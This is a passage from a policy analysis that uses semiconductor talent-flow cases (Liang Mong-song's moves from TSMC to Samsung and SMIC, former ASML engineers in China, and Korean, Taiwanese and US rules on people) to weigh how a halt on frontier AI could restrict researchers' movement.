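The beneficiary was a TSMC supplier from a friendly country. TSMC has also sued Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice-president, for joining the American chipmaker Intel, relying on a non-compete agreement, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Sues Ex-Executive Over Move to Join Intel* (2025). Taiwan's rules protect its industry against everyone, including companies from friendly countries. A halt would need to stop researchers only from joining host states, and could let them move freely between signatories.

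### South Korea's core technologies

South Korea's 2006 industrial technology law lets the government designate national core technologies. There are now more than 70, including advanced memory chips. Companies need approval to export those developed with public money, and must report exports of the others. A separate law, in force since 2022, allows companies to have key engineers designated as specialists. A company can then agree with these engineers on limits to moving to foreign competitors, and can ask the government for their travel records if it suspects a leak.

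This is closer to individual monitoring than anything in Taiwan's campaign, but the state can follow an engineer's movements only after a company decides that the engineer matters. The government has also tried offering such people other work. In 2023 its patent office hired 30 experienced chip specialists, with an average age of nearly 54, as examiners, partly to keep them from taking jobs abroad. The scheme was small, but it offered work to the retired and nearly retired engineers whom company monitoring tends to miss.

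South Korean courts were lenient until recently. Of 33 first-instance verdicts under the technology law in 2021, about 88 per cent were acquittals or suspended sentences, and only two people went to prison. In 2024 the judiciary raised the recommended maximum sentence for leaking a core technology abroad to 18 years, and in 2025 the legislature raised the maximum fine from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion.

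In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for giving memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company he had joined in 2016. By then CXMT had had years to use the technology. That December prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer generation of Samsung memory. They said one engineer had copied about 600 steps of the manufacturing process by hand, which would leave no trace on a computer network. CXMT had begun mass-producing that generation in 2023.

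In 2023 prosecutors accused a former Samsung executive of using stolen plans to design a copy of a Samsung chip factory, to be built in the Chinese city of Xi'an. He had allegedly recruited many South Korean engineers. The factory was never built because a promised investment of about 8 trillion won did not arrive, whereas an AI laboratory with as many staff could have begun work with rented chips.

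Police found 22 overseas leaks of technology in 2023 and 27 in 2024, 20 of them involving China. The number rose while courts were becoming stricter, but police were also giving the crime more attention. It is also too early to judge the effect of the longer sentences that courts began to impose in 2024, because cases like the one at CXMT can take eight or nine years to reach a verdict.

### The American rule on people

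In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Since then, "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and anyone in the United States) have also needed a licence to support Chinese plants that make advanced chips. For processors, this covers plants that use three-dimensional transistors, which are typical of processes at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. Support includes servicing a machine or arranging a delivery, even if none of the equipment is American.

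Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American equipment makers withdrew people from Chinese plants. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies that month, so the rule threatened the Chinese industry's leaders as well as its technicians. The US government later exempted Americans working for companies based in the United States and many allied countries.

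Nobody has published a count of how many people left their Chinese jobs for good. At least one prominent executive, Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, kept his job and later changed his nationality from American back to Chinese. Still, the rule seems to have moved more people, and faster, than the raids in Taiwan did, without any well-known trial of an engineer. Employers enforced it because they could lose their own access to American technology. Many of the people it covered also had families or property in the United States, which gave them a reason to comply.

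A signatory could do the same with researchers employed by multinational companies. This would be much less effective against a host state's own laboratory, which has no American business to protect and can offer its recruits a new citizenship.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC and Samsung

The career of Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer, shows how much expertise one very senior person can take to new employers despite a contract, deferred pay and a court order. In *The Liang Mong-song Story*, Chen (2015) reconstructs his first move from confidential court judgments and from interviews, including one with the judge.

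Liang joined TSMC in 1992 and became one of its two or three most important researchers. He helped develop the FinFET, a transistor with a raised fin that wastes less electricity. Over 17 years TSMC paid him NT$626.9 million, or about $1.2 million a year at the exchange rate in Chen's article. He seems to have left over a missed promotion rather than pay. When the head of research retired in 2006, TSMC split the job into two posts, gave both to other people, one of them Lo Wei-jen, and put Liang in charge of finding new uses for older technology. Liang told the court that he felt "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated".

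TSMC had withheld half of the shares Liang received as bonuses, and he would lose them if he joined a competitor within two years of leaving. This is the same method as deferred retention pay, and it worked badly. Liang resigned in 2009, saying he would teach in Taiwan, but six months later he was a visiting professor at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which belongs to the Samsung group. When TSMC questioned him, he promised never to join Samsung. TSMC believed him and paid out the shares, worth more than NT$100 million (about $3.2 million), in three instalments. He became chief technology officer of Samsung's processor division in July 2011, two months after the last instalment.

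TSMC argued that he had been helping Samsung all along. He taught one course of three hours a week but spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea. Investigators hired by TSMC found that he actually taught at Samsung's training institute, inside its factory complex, and that his ten students were experienced Samsung employees. If TSMC was right, the withheld shares delayed his change of title but not his help to Samsung.

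The courts then took years to act:

- TSMC sued in late 2011. The first court ordered Liang to protect its secrets but let him keep working for Samsung, partly because TSMC had sidelined him.
- In May 2014 a higher court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.
- In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld the ban, with only months left to run, according to CIO's *TSMC wins case in trade secret battle with Samsung*.

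*TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung*, an account by the law firm TIPLO, notes that no Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after his non-compete agreement expired. The order still came too late to have much effect. Samsung began mass production with FinFETs in December 2014, at least six months before TSMC. A month later, Chen still described Liang as an executive at Samsung's research headquarters in Seoul.

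It is harder to establish how much of Samsung's success came from Liang. TSMC commissioned an electron microscope study of both companies' chips and gave it to the court. The study found that Samsung's 65-nanometre chips had resembled those of its partner IBM, but that its next three generations looked more and more like TSMC's, with seven important steps nearly identical. This is good evidence that TSMC's methods reached Samsung, but it does not show who brought them, because five former colleagues had gone with Liang and competitors routinely take each other's chips apart. A brokerage expected TSMC to lose more than $1 billion in orders from Apple. Apple divided the orders for that year's phone processor between the two companies and gave TSMC the whole order for the next one, so Samsung's lead was short.

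### Liang at SMIC

In 2017 Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC, in China. Clarke, in *SMIC doesn't know whether co-CEO will resign*, credits him with much of the company's move to 14-nanometre FinFETs, which it began to mass-produce in 2019. In a 2020 letter, Liang claimed that SMIC had developed every process from 28 to 7 nanometres since he arrived, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. He also credited the work of more than 2,000 engineers under him. The Wccftech article says 200 engineers came with him from Samsung, but that figure may be unreliable.

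A company that recruits a star engineer can still struggle to keep him, as SMIC did with Liang. He wrote a resignation letter after SMIC appointed his former boss from TSMC as vice-chairman without consulting him. SMIC's shares fell by almost 10 per cent when the news came out, Fortune reported in *Shares of China's chief chipmaker plunge after co-CEO departs without warning* (2020). The company had already bought Liang a $3 million home, according to Zafar's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest*. Liang stayed, and the vice-chairman left after 11 months.

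In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, which Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* links to Liang's work at SMIC. The United States had been trying to keep China from making chips this advanced. SMIC made the processor on older machines, without EUV, by printing the finest layers in several passes. Liang was still joint chief executive in October 2026, when SETN's *梁孟松低調神隱4年* reported that SMIC had granted him more shares that April.

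SMIC in 2017 is probably the best comparison for a host state that already has chips. It had factories, thousands of engineers and legally purchased machines, but lacked people who had taken a company through the next few generations of chip technology. Two years after Liang arrived, it was producing FinFETs. He cannot have done this alone, and SMIC might eventually have managed without him. Still, the case resembles Los Alamos, where an expert in fluid dynamics joined a laboratory that needed that skill.

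### The former ASML engineers

Unlike Liang, who worked openly for a known employer, the engineers who left ASML for a project in Shenzhen worked in secret. Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a Reuters investigation, reports that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025. Most of the account comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, though Reuters confirmed some details with others. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

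Government policy documents show that China's 2019 recruitment drive offered chip experts working abroad help to buy a home and a bonus for signing, with the minimum set somewhere between $420,000 and $700,000. Bonuses of $700,000 for a hundred recruits would cost $70 million, less than a third of the price of one EUV machine. One institute involved in the project advertised salaries with no upper limit. Two other people told Reuters that China had given passports to some recruits who had become citizens of other countries and let them keep both nationalities, which Chinese law does not allow.

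One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues, who were also using aliases, and he had to call them by those names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building or even that they were there. Huawei coordinates the wider effort and keeps its teams apart so that few employees know the effort's scope. Some employees sleep on site during the working week.

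Many recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired. ASML told Reuters that it "cannot control or restrict where former employees work", and European privacy law limits its ability to track them. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and continues to operate in Beijing. The Dutch government was still preparing rules requiring universities and research institutes to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. Such screening may keep spies out of laboratories, but it would not affect engineers who retire from ASML with clean records.

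Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology, worked openly at an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An analyst reading patents could easily have found him and learned what he was working on, but would have found nothing about the people working under false names in Shenzhen.

The machine they built produces extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip by the time of the report. It fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a bus. Its main weakness is its optics, because the team has struggled to get mirrors like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wants the machine to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. In 2026 Reuters still described it as years from production.

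ASML took about 18 years to go from its prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. If China does it in five, the former ASML staff will be part of the reason. Reuters' sources say that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. But China also knew that the method worked, bought parts from old machines through intermediaries, and had thousands of engineers on the wider project.

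The project is also a way to pass on the veterans' tacit knowledge before they retire for good. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from lithography machines while a camera over each desk records how they do it, and they earn bonuses for success. Once the graduates have learned this knowledge, persuading the veterans to come home would achieve much less.

### What the controls delayed

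The controls on machines have probably delayed China far more than the controls on people. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China. Reuters' sources agree that export restrictions slowed the country for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Chinese companies are still trying to make up for the lack of EUV machines. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes a Huawei design that is supposed to fit more transistors on a chip without EUV.

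It is difficult to name a generation of chips that was delayed by a rule on people. The American rule disrupted Chinese plants, but it took effect alongside new limits on equipment, so nobody can separate their effects. Denying equipment may also make experts more attractive to recruit. The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent* argues that China has relied more on hiring because sanctions cannot easily block people. The timing only partly supports this. China began its recruitment drive three years before the broad controls of 2022, but Washington had been pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines since 2018.

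The table shows how long the recruits took to produce results.

| Recruits | Arrival | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and five colleagues at Samsung | 2009 to 2011 | FinFET mass production, December 2014 | 3 to 5 years |
| Liang at SMIC | 2017 | FinFET mass production, 2019 | 2 years |
| Liang at SMIC | 2017 | 7-nanometre phone processor, 2023 | 6 years |
| ASML veterans in China | From 2019 | Prototype producing EUV light, early 2025 | Up to 6 years |
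| ASML veterans in China | From 2019 | Working chips, if the project meets its targets | 9 to 11 years |

At most estimated rates of algorithmic progress, the halt's hundredfold margin would close in one to seven years, so delays like these would be valuable. But much of the time went into equipment that an AI laboratory would not have to invent. A batch of advanced chips takes roughly three months to pass through a factory, so an engineer can make about four consecutive full attempts a year. Sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days, or 20 such runs a year. Chip engineers can test many changes side by side and check single steps more quickly, so the real difference is smaller than five to one. Still, an AI researcher who arrived in a host state that had chips could be useful within weeks.

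Monitoring companies would also work less well for AI than for chips. A secret chip factory needs suppliers, but a secret AI laboratory small enough to use unmonitored chips may not need any after its first purchase. Inspectors could watch the owners of large data centres much as they would watch TSMC, but to find smaller laboratories they would have to know what individual researchers were doing. There are few enough frontier researchers for a government to stay in touch with them, even after they resign or retire. A government in the European Union would probably need a new law to do so, since ASML cannot keep track even of the people who know how to build its most valuable machine.

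Liang's reason for leaving TSMC should also worry a government that plans to move frontier researchers into other work. TSMC kept paying him extremely well, but gave him a project he thought beneath him while other people took the posts he wanted. A halt would put many of the best AI researchers in that position at once. Officials could make the change easier to accept by letting senior researchers lead the new programmes and choose their own problems within the permitted fields. Liang could not have known when he resigned that TSMC's project would turn out to be a good one, or that the man who later ran it would become one of the founder's two successors.
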